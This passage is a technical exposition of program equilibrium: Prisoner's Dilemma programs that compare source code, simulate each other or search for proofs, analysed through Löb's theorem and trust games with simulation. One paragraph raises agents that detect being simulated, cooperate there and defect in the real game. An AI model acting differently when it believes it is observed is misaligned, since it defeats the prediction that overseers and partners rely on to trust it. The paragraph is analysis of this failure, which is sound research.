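That makes cooperation fragile. Suppose Column adds a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips. The program still executes the same instructions, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and both players get 0. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives two more examples in Filan's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*: an extra space, and the same rule written with its two branches in the opposite order. Players can agree on a text beforehand, but if they write their programs separately, they will almost never produce the same one.

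Filan points out that the altered program does behave differently in one respect, since it cooperates with copies of its new text and not with the original. Column can remove this difference by submitting a program that stores the original CliqueBot's text and cooperates only with opponents that match it. This program returns the same action as CliqueBot against every opponent, but Row's CliqueBot still defects against it because the texts differ. Column's program cooperates with Row's, so Column gets −1.

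### Running the opponent

A program that runs its opponent responds to what the opponent does, however its author wrote it. The obvious version copies the result:

```
mirror(opponent):
    return opponent(mirror)
```

This works well against an opponent that reaches a decision by itself. If Row submits `mirror` first and Column then chooses a program, Column has a good reason to submit one that cooperates. But if both players submit `mirror`, the two programs run each other forever, the problem that led Howard to set a time limit. More computing time would not help, because nothing in either program determines whether the answer is "cooperate" or "defect".

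*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this with one extra line of code. The program, called the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates with a small probability ε (epsilon) without looking at its opponent, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its action.

```
FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:   return "cooperate"
    otherwise:            return opponent(FairBot)
```

When two copies meet, each call in the chain has a probability ε of ending it. The chain exceeds *n* calls with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so the program stops with probability one. The expected number of calls is 1/ε, counting the first. With ε = 0.01 this is 100 calls, and the chain exceeds 500 calls less than 1% of the time.

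The last call in the chain returns "cooperate", and each earlier call repeats the answer of the call after it, so two copies of the program always cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation only when the ε line takes effect, which happens with probability ε.

To find out when two FairBots form a program equilibrium, suppose that Column submits FairBot and Row submits a program that cooperates with probability *c* against it. Column's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*. As before, cooperating costs Row 1 and Column's cooperation is worth 3 to Row, so Row's expected payoff is

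3[ε + (1 − ε)*c*] − *c* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*c*.

If ε is below 2/3, Row's expected payoff rises with *c*, so Row does best by always cooperating, which yields 2. If ε is above 2/3, Row does better by always defecting, which yields 3ε. Two FairBots are therefore an equilibrium when ε is at most 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same bound for a game in which every payoff is one higher. The players needn't use the same ε, and one of them can set ε to zero and submit `mirror`, because the other program will end the chain.

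The bound agrees with the break-even accuracy of 2/3 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. FairBot matches a constant cooperator every time and a constant defector with probability 1 − ε, so its average accuracy is 1 − ε/2. By Lewis's formula, cooperation has the higher expected payoff only if this average exceeds 2/3, so ε must be below 2/3.

| ε | Expected calls when two FairBots meet | FairBot's payoff against a constant defector | The defector's payoff |
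|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | −0.67 | 2 |

A smaller ε makes the program cooperate less often with defectors, but it also makes the chain of calls longer. Filan thought the long chains wasteful because they only return an answer that was already certain. Oesterheld replied that a good compiler, the software that translates source code into machine instructions, might recognise this pattern and skip the intermediate calls.

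The derivation assumes that Row's program cooperates as often in the real game as when Column's program runs it. A program that could distinguish the simulation from the real game, like the clock-reading agent in Newcomb's problem, could cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and get a payoff of 3. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, count this among the main limitations of simulation and expect it to be harder to prevent as AI agents become more capable.

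### What FairBot inherits from tit for tat

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld argues that FairBot does much the same within a single game, with the ε line serving as the first round. The construction extends to other two-player games and to any strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move. It can't reproduce grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, because grim trigger depends on a longer history than one simulation provides.

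FairBot is much less fragile than CliqueBot, since comments and spacing in the opponent's code don't affect the action FairBot copies. It also cooperates with the main proof-based programs, which the next section covers.

Like tit for tat, FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Filan thought this was a pity, but Oesterheld was less sure, because the opponent's author might have picked a program at random from a sequence. The first program in the sequence always cooperates, and each later one cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. A program that defects against the first would then lose the cooperation of the second. Whether to exploit a program that always cooperates therefore depends on how likely its author is to have chosen it this way.

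### Three or more players

With three players, the natural extension is to run both opponents with probability 1 − ε and cooperate if both runs return "cooperate". Cooper and colleagues show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this fails. Each call starts an average of 2(1 − ε) new ones, so if ε is below 1/2 the simulations multiply faster than they end. Let *h* be the probability that a call eventually stops. It either stops at once or waits for two further calls to stop, so

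*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*².

The solutions are *h* = 1 and *h* = ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below 1/2, the second solution is smaller, and the probability of stopping never exceeds it. With ε = 0.01, the programs reach a decision only about 1% of the time. An ε above 1/2 would make them stop, but they would then cooperate blindly more than half the time.

Sometimes one simulation is enough. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector adds 2 to its own. Each program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs one of the other two, chosen at random, and copies it. If one player defects with probability *q*, each of the others defects with some probability *p*, either because it ran the defector or because it ran the third program and that run defected:

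*p* = ½(1 − ε)*q* + ½(1 − ε)*p*, so *p* = *q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

The defector gains *q* and loses 2*p*. Defecting doesn't pay if ε is at most 1/3.

This works because defection punishes everyone, so no player needs to know who defected first. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 to each of the three players or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish one of them by transferring 3 from that player to the other. A player gains 5 by defecting, so player 1's punishment of 3 is a deterrent only if the other player also withdraws their contribution, in which case the defector loses another 3. But if player 1 runs player 2's program and it defects, player 2 may have defected first or may be retaliating against player 3, so player 1 can't tell from a single simulation which of them to punish.

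### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues make all the simulations stop at the same point, which allows many simulations without an explosion in their number. Suppose every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first number below ε. If ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.63, 0.27, 0.88, 0.04, this is the fourth number, so three numbers precede it.

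The program then runs all the players' programs, including its own, on shortened lists. When three numbers are removed, the list begins with 0.04, so each program acts immediately. When two are removed, each program first runs the others on the list with three removed, then responds to the result. When one is removed, each program has two earlier steps to respond to. The program now has a history of three simulated rounds, and it chooses its real action as if playing the fourth. None of the simulated programs has access to the number of rounds that will follow, so each has to act as if it might be punished in a later one.

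The number of calls still grows quickly. With three players and ten imaginary rounds, the plain version makes more than a million calls, but only 30 distinct simulations. If at least two programs have an ε below 1/2, the plain version's expected running time is infinite, even though the programs stop with probability one. Storing and reusing results makes the expected time finite, and it grows only polynomially in 1/ε if the rule for choosing an action from the history is fast.

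Cooper and colleagues show that programs with shared random numbers can reach nearly all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem, namely those in which each player gets strictly more than the others could hold them to. A program might try to escape punishment by also using private random numbers, so the simulations record a special mark in place of any action that used them. The other programs can punish this mark as they would a defection.

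The players have to agree on more than they do with the original FairBot, including which public source of random numbers to use and how to use it. There are many such sources and, as Filan objected, the choice isn't obvious. Oesterheld accepted this as a drawback of the method. If players choose different values of ε, the programs still stop, at the first random number below all of those values, but their play no longer corresponds neatly to a repeated game.

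Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, instead use a device to coordinate the agents. Before two agents act, the device shows them a simulation of their encounter. The simulated agents have first watched a simulation of their own encounter, and so on. At each level, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of not running a simulation, which ends the nesting. This setup is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game.

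The simulations must be nested. If the simulated agents watched no simulation themselves, an agent that saw one would know it was in the real game, where its action could no longer influence the opponent, and it would defect. With nesting, an agent that defects gains only if it is in the real game. Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on. With a 1% chance of refusal, an agent that defects has a 1% chance of getting 3 and otherwise gets 0, an average of 0.03 compared with 2 for cooperating. The device doesn't guarantee fairness, though, because one agent can use the same threat to force the other to accept being exploited in, say, every tenth round.

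### When the random numbers are private

If an opponent draws its own random numbers, a simulator can work out the probability of each action or run the opponent's program once to get a sample, but the opponent's real action will come from a separate draw.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma this hardly matters. Row's expected payoff against FairBot is linear in *c*, so Row gains nothing by randomising. FairBot often fails to match a randomising opponent's actual action, but it still makes cooperation the opponent's best choice.

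It matters more in a trust game from Cooper and colleagues. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can be fair and return $4, or greedy and keep everything. Suppose player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money if that run is fair. If player 2 is fair with probability *f*, player 2's expected payoff is

*f*[2*f* + 6(1 − *f*)] = 6*f* − 4*f*².

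Player 2's payoff is highest at *f* = 3/4, where it is $2.25, compared with $2 for always being fair. With a single sample, then, player 2 does best by sometimes being greedy. If player 1 runs the program twice with fresh random numbers and sends the money only if both runs are fair, player 2's payoff becomes 6*f*² − 4*f*³. This is highest at *f* = 1, so two samples are enough to make always being fair player 2's best choice.

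Player 1 can take two samples because player 2's program doesn't run anything. Repeated samples are harder to get when all the programs simulate each other. Cooper and colleagues study a version of their program that uses private lists of random numbers and runs the others on its own list. It produces a history of many imaginary rounds, but an opponent can base its choice in every round on the same number further down the list. The opponent then defects in every round or in none, so the whole history provides only one sample. This version can't sustain the fair outcome in the trust game.

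With three players, two punishers may also fail to act together. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer alone can't stop a defector. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using the trick with the single number. Each of the others detects a defection in its own simulation with probability 3/4, and both detect one only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate averages 10.75 pieces if they respond with lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting, both more than the 10 from cooperating.

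Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs, however elaborate, can sustain full cooperation in the pirates' game if they have only private random numbers, use each other's code only by running it, and don't stall forever as a punishment. The definition of simulation-based also restricts which programs they may use as inputs, because otherwise a program could bring text comparison back in by running its opponent against CliqueBot. CliqueBot-style programs can sustain cooperation among the pirates, so text comparison achieves more than simulation in this game, even though adding a space breaks it.

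The negative result holds only for some games. If each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, private random numbers are enough to sustain any payoffs that players can reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them. This covers the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here and the game in which player 1 has to punish the right defector. In the latter, full cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6. It is still unknown exactly which outcomes simulation-based programs can sustain in general.

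### Paying to simulate

So far simulation has used only computing time, and the programs have been committed to acting on the result. Kovařík and colleagues instead consider a player who can pay to learn the opponent's exact action and then makes the best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the player would gain nothing by paying, since defecting is the best reply to either action. FairBot can support cooperation only because its code commits it to copying the opponent's action.

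Simulation is more useful when the problem is trust. In their main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Alice loses the $100,000 and Bobble takes $150,000. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money. Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the system and learn what it will do. In equilibrium, she can't always simulate, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she could save the fee. She also can't always trust the system without simulating it, because Bobble would then defect.

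In the equilibrium that helps them both, Bobble defects 7% of the time, which makes Alice's expected loss from blind trust (7% of $100,000) equal to the simulation fee. Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the rest of the time. A defecting Bobble therefore expects $150,000/6 = $25,000, the same as from cooperating. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. A lower fee would make Bobble defect less often, but Alice would still simulate five times in six. Walking away without simulating also remains an equilibrium.

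Alice predicts Bobble perfectly whenever she pays to simulate it, but she doesn't always pay, so Bobble still gets away with some defections. Kovařík and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem resembles a trust game with simulation, except that Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule and doesn't weigh the costs of predicting.

A later paper, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), lets the simulated player keep its random draws private, so the simulator learns only the probabilities. In its example, Alice considers lending $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will act for him. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it defects, Bob takes her $100,000. Alice can inspect the robot for $2,000.

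Bob could submit a robot that always cooperates, but Alice would also trust one that cooperates 99% of the time. He can keep lowering the rate to about 83.3%, where her expected gain from trusting is almost nothing. At that rate she can't recover the $2,000, so she has no reason to inspect the robot, and without inspection Bob's best choice is a robot that defects. She walks away, just as she would if inspection were impossible. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation creates no equilibrium that is better for both players in any game where the simulated player sees the other's move before acting, as long as its replies never leave both players worse off than they could be.

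Simulation becomes useful again if Alice has a safer option. Suppose she can also trust Bob partially, which gains her $10,000 if the robot cooperates and loses her only $25,000 if it defects. The robot can't tell which option she has chosen. If it cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice does better with partial trust than with full trust, and Bob earns less. Bob therefore has a reason to keep the rate at about 88%, where Alice still makes a profit. If inspection is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which both gain.

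Private random numbers can even make cooperation possible. In an example from the 2023 paper, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100, after which one of them protects their share with a password. If the other can easily simulate the exact choice of password, they will steal the money, so the first refuses to join and both miss out on the earnings. If the simulation reveals only the probability of each password, it doesn't help the other person guess the right one, so the first can join.

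## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that search for proofs about each other

A program can predict its opponent without running it, by searching for a proof about what the opponent will do. Barasz and colleagues study a program of this kind called FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(FairBot) == "cooperate":   return "cooperate"
    else:                                                        return "defect"
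```

The ε-grounded FairBot of the previous section runs its opponent instead. From here on, "FairBot" alone means the proof-based program.

The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Gödel numbers can encode proofs as well as programs, so PA can express statements such as "this program cooperates with that one" and "this statement has a proof". Logicians generally take PA to be sound, meaning it proves only true statements.

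FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because CooperateBot's single line of code makes it easy to prove that it always cooperates. FairBot defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because a sound proof system cannot prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates.

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. That makes it unexploitable, meaning no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates, so it never gets −1. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, but its cooperation isn't robust, because it cooperates only with programs whose text is exactly the same as its own.

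Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, but this is harder to see because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, which seems to mean that both searches must fail. Critch (2016) put a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that all of them either gave the wrong answer at first or defended the right one with an invalid argument. The first proof that two FairBots cooperate was by Vladimir Slepnev, who also wrote the 2009 post listing ways to build Newcomb's predictor.

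### Löb's theorem and the two FairBots

The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*P* for "PA has a proof of *P*". Löb's theorem states:

If PA proves □*P* → *P*, then PA proves *P*.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □*P* → *P*, the statement that *P* is true if PA can prove it, only when PA can prove *P* itself. This is surprising because □*P* → *P* means only that a proof of *P* would be reliable, and one might expect PA to prove that about every statement.

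Suppose two FairBots, whose source code may differ, play each other. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of *B*, so □*B* → *A*. Likewise, □*A* → *B*. PA can prove both from the programs' code.
2. If *A* and *B* both have proofs, then both are true: (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*).
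3. Anyone with a proof of "*A* and *B*" can extract a proof of each part: □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
5. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "*A* and *B*" as *P*. So PA proves "*A* and *B*".

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and each gets 2.

Step 5 is the main step, and its proof seems to appear from nowhere. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) explains where the proof comes from. Let *C* stand for "both programs cooperate". A standard construction in logic produces a self-referential sentence Ψ that amounts to "if Ψ has a proof, then *C*". Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can then prove "if Ψ has a proof, then *C*", and it can also prove that Ψ has a proof, by checking that proof. So PA can prove *C*. By step 4, if *C* has a proof, then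 *C* is true. So if Ψ has a proof, then *C* is true. This conclusion amounts to Ψ, and PA can carry out the reasoning that led to it, so Ψ has a proof. Therefore *C* is true.

The argument avoids an infinite regress because it uses only the rule each program follows, without tracing one program's search inside the other's. Critch and colleagues compare this to a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it.

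Two copies of FairBot cooperate, even though mutual defection might seem just as consistent, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates and defects otherwise. A proof of defection would not change what it does. If it instead defected on finding a proof of defection and cooperated otherwise, two copies would defect, as CupodBot shows below.

The proof depends on the rule and not on the text, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They don't need the same axioms either. Barasz and colleagues show that a FairBot using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent cooperates with one using PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

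Critch points out that this result is awkward for causal decision theory, which favours defecting here as it does against a psychological twin. No program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it, so none can get the payoff of 3 that seems to justify defecting.

### PrudentBot and the need for a stronger system

Like the ε-grounded version, FairBot doesn't exploit CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw, and illustrate it with someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. Few people would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

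Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3. The first test, which FairBot also uses, makes both programs unexploitable.

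PrudentBot needs the stronger system to check opponents that search for proofs themselves. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To confirm that FairBot defects, PrudentBot must prove that no such proof exists. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but if PA were inconsistent, it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate. So the proof requires the assumption that PA is consistent.

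If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it follows from Löb's theorem. Let *P* be "0 = 1". If PA could prove that it has no proof of *P*, it could prove □*P* → *P*, because a conditional with a false first part is true. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove *P*, so it would be inconsistent.

PA+1 has the missing assumption as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can verify that this proof exists. This settles the second condition. The first condition then leads to the same circle of implications as with two FairBots, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would no longer cooperate with copies of itself.

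PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. PA can prove that CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, and it can also prove that FairBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that uses only proofs about how its opponent treats it therefore can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that any such program that cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

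No program does best against every opponent, because for any program *X*, someone could write an opponent that defects against *X* and cooperates with everything else. Programs can also fail to cooperate with opponents that don't single them out. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of FairBot variants whose cooperation can be proved only with stronger and stronger consistency assumptions. FairBot and PrudentBot both fail to reach mutual cooperation with variants far enough along the series, even though their proof searches have no length limit.

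### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described is not a program anyone could run, because against DefectBot it would search forever. A practical version needs a proof budget *k*, the greatest length of proof it will search through. Critch and colleagues study two programs of this kind, here called DupocBot and CupodBot:

- DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.
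- CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates.

The budget can change the outcome even against the simplest opponents. With a budget of ten characters, which is too few for a proof that DefectBot defects, CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. With a billion characters (about 200,000 pages), it finds a proof and defects.

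Cooperation between two DupocBots requires a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs, which Critch supplied. Write □ₖ*P* for "*P* has a proof of at most *k* characters". Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and let *f*(*k*) be a computable function that grows fast enough. The bounded theorem states:

If the system proves that □_f(k) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for all *k*, then there is a threshold *K* such that the system proves *p*(*k*) for all *k* > *K*.

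For two DupocBots, *f*(*k*) is *k*, and *p*(*k*) is the statement that DupocBot with budget *k* cooperates with its copy. If this statement has a proof of at most *k* characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes the statement true. So the condition holds, and the theorem gives a proof of cooperation for every budget above the threshold.

That proof also has to fit within the budget. The theorem provides a single proof of fixed length that covers all large *k*. Applying it to a particular budget *k* adds little more than the digits of *k*, and even a trillion has only 13 digits. The proof therefore fits once *k* is large enough. The theorem doesn't give the threshold, so it doesn't establish that a given budget, such as a trillion characters, is enough.

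Critch assumes that the proof system can describe any computable function, write the number *k* in roughly log *k* characters, and define abbreviations within a proof. For any proof of *n* characters, the system must also be able to prove in at most *e*(*n*) characters that the proof is valid, where *e* is some computable function. The faster *e* grows, the faster *f* must grow. Critch expects *e*(*n*) to be roughly proportional to *n* in practical systems, in which case *f* only has to outgrow every multiple of log *k*.

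The two programs can cooperate even if their text and budgets differ. Critch proves that any two programs cooperate with each other if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will, provided that both budgets are large enough and allow longer proofs for longer opponents. In a version by Critch and colleagues for programs that randomise, each copy cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least *q*. For large budgets, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 98% when *q* is 0.99.

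Two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other and get 0 each, even though CupodBot seems the friendlier of the two programs because it cooperates by default and never defects against a cooperator. If there is a short proof that they defect, they find it and defect, and the bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues suggest that, similarly, two institutions that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal might stop cooperating once they open their records.

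Searching for a proof takes a great deal of computation. Critch and colleagues analyze a search that tries every string of printable characters in turn. With 100 such characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50, and a useful proof would be much longer. The order of the search doesn't affect the theorem, so both programs can try the known proof of their mutual cooperation first and stop in a fraction of a second. However, a stored proof works only for opponents similar enough to the ones it was written for.

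### Exchanging the two actions

Löb's theorem doesn't show what DupocBot and CupodBot do when they play each other. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but couldn't prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions. If so, DupocBot must be the one that defects, because it is unexploitable. This argument fell short of a proof because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. If a proof system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, for example, a statement about one action might have a shorter proof than the mirrored statement about the other.

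Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap in 2026 by choosing a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. Their system, S, is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action. An extra axiom states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. S includes this axiom written in both orders, so swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

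When DupocBot and CupodBot play each other with the same budget *k*, DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and so turns each of these statements into the other. If either statement has a proof of at most *k* symbols, the other does too, and the two searches therefore succeed or fail together.

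If both searches succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate even though CupodBot had found a proof that it defects. This is impossible in a sound system, so both searches fail. DupocBot then defects by default and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates by default and gets −1. This holds for every search budget, so a larger one doesn't help CupodBot. The argument applies only to S and other systems with the same symmetry.

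Duclaux and colleagues also checked their results in Lean, a programming language whose core verifies every step of a mathematical proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. Because Lean checks the proofs, readers don't have to trust the agents once they have checked that ten basic definitions mean what they should. More than half of the code establishes how much work it takes to check a proof within S, which earlier research had assumed. The resulting bound on that work is a polynomial of degree 16, much weaker than the proportional growth assumed by Critch and colleagues. It is still enough for the bounded theorem, because the theorem applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with *k*.

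Duclaux and colleagues also prove that DIMCID, another program from the 2022 paper, defects against every opponent if its budget is large enough. This corrects Critch and colleagues, who thought that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". If there were a proof that DIMCID defects, that statement would be provable too, because its first part would be false. DIMCID would then find the proof of the statement and defect. Since a proof that DIMCID defects would lead it to defect, the bounded theorem implies that such a proof exists. DIMCID therefore proves that CooperateBot will defect if DIMCID cooperates, which is true only because DIMCID doesn't cooperate.

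### Proving that a search failed

A program often acts as it does because its search for a proof finds nothing. To predict such a program, an opponent needs a proof that the search fails, and this proof can be longer than any proof the search checks.

Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, a relative of the contrary program in Newcomb's problem. When it plays its own copy, AntiBot searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. If every failed search with budget *k* had a proof of at most *k* symbols showing what the program did as a result, there would be a proof of that length that AntiBot defects. AntiBot would have found it, contradicting the fact that its search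 failed.

This matters when DupocBot meets CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot isn't CupodBot, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates only if there is a proof of at most *k* symbols that this search, which also has budget *k*, fails. If such a proof exists, both get 2. Otherwise DupocBot defects and gets 3, and CupodTrollBot gets −1.

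Nobody knows which of these happens. Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to an open question about consistency. For any number *n*, S can prove that no proof in S of at most *n* symbols reaches a contradiction, because there are only finitely many such proofs to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof of this statement has at least *n*^ε symbols, for some ε above 0. If DupocBot found its proof about CupodTrollBot, it would follow that the statement can be proved in roughly *n* symbols, but nobody knows whether it can.

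Duclaux and colleagues worked through all 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program against its own copy, and settled 69 of them for large budgets. The other nine all depend on this type of question, and each involves either DupocBot or CIMCIC, a related program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. In one of the nine, DupocBot faces a program that doesn't search for proofs. This program runs its opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what its opponent did. DupocBot defects against DefectBot because its search fails, so the program cooperates with DupocBot. To prove that, DupocBot would have to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails.

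PrudentBot has the same problem when its budget is limited. Its second test requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which for DupocBot means a proof that a search fails. In the unlimited case PrudentBot could use PA+1, but here every program uses S. If proofs of failure don't fit within the budget, the limited PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs on which Duclaux and colleagues tested it, including its own copy. If they do fit, it cooperates with DupocBot, CIMCIC and its own copy. Going through every possible proof of up to *k* symbols and checking each one is itself a proof that the search fails, so PrudentBot's author could give the second test a much larger budget. But the length of that proof grows exponentially with *k*.

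### Proof-based and simulation-based programs together

Players who write their programs separately may not choose the same method of prediction. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that this needn't prevent cooperation. When DupocBot meets the ε-grounded FairBot, two facts follow from their code:

1. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates.
2. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's action.

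Together they imply that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that it cooperates. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so DupocBot cooperates and the ε-grounded FairBot copies it.

CIMCIC's case is easier and doesn't need Löb's theorem, because CIMCIC tries to prove exactly the second fact, with itself in place of DupocBot.

The original PrudentBot can't prove that the ε-grounded FairBot always defects against DefectBot, because the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot therefore requires proof only that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This version cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε = 0.01, for example, it cooperates when θ = 0.99. When θ = 0.995, it defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only 1% of the time.

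If ε is at most 2/3 and θ at most 1 − ε, then any two of DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other, and each pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot defects against all four. Oesterheld's proofs mostly ignore limits on proof length, so they don't settle the question about PrudentBot with a limited budget. When the ε-grounded FairBot simulates an opponent that searches for proofs, it has to run that search too, however long it is.

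### What a failed search tells the predictor

The table shows how DupocBot does as a predictor in S when it and its opponent have large budgets.

| Opponent | Opponent's action | DupocBot's search | Payoffs (DupocBot, opponent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Finds a proof | 2, 2 |
| Copy of DupocBot | Cooperates | Finds a proof | 2, 2 |
| CIMCIC | Cooperates | Finds a proof | 2, 2 |
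| DefectBot | Defects | Finds nothing | 0, 0 |
| CupodBot | Cooperates | Finds nothing | 3, −1 |
| CupodTrollBot | Cooperates | Unknown | 3, −1 or 2, 2 |

When DupocBot finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, its forecast is as reliable as the axioms and the machine that runs the programs. If it finds no proof, it defects, whether the opponent is a defector or a cooperator whose cooperation has no short proof. If that defection counts as a forecast of defection, DupocBot's only errors are about such cooperators.

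An opponent can do better by cooperating with DupocBot even if the proof search fails more than half the time. Let *s* be the probability that the search succeeds when the opponent cooperates. An opponent that cooperates gets 2 if DupocBot finds a proof and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected payoff is 2*s* − (1 − *s*) = 3*s* − 1. An opponent that defects always gets 0. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff when *s* is above 1/3. This agrees with the break-even accuracy of 2/3, since accuracies of 1/3 for cooperators and 100% for defectors average 2/3.

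In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × *s*, where *s* is the fraction of one-boxers for whom the search succeeds. Two-boxing has a guaranteed payoff of $1,000, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if *s* is greater than 1 in 1,000.

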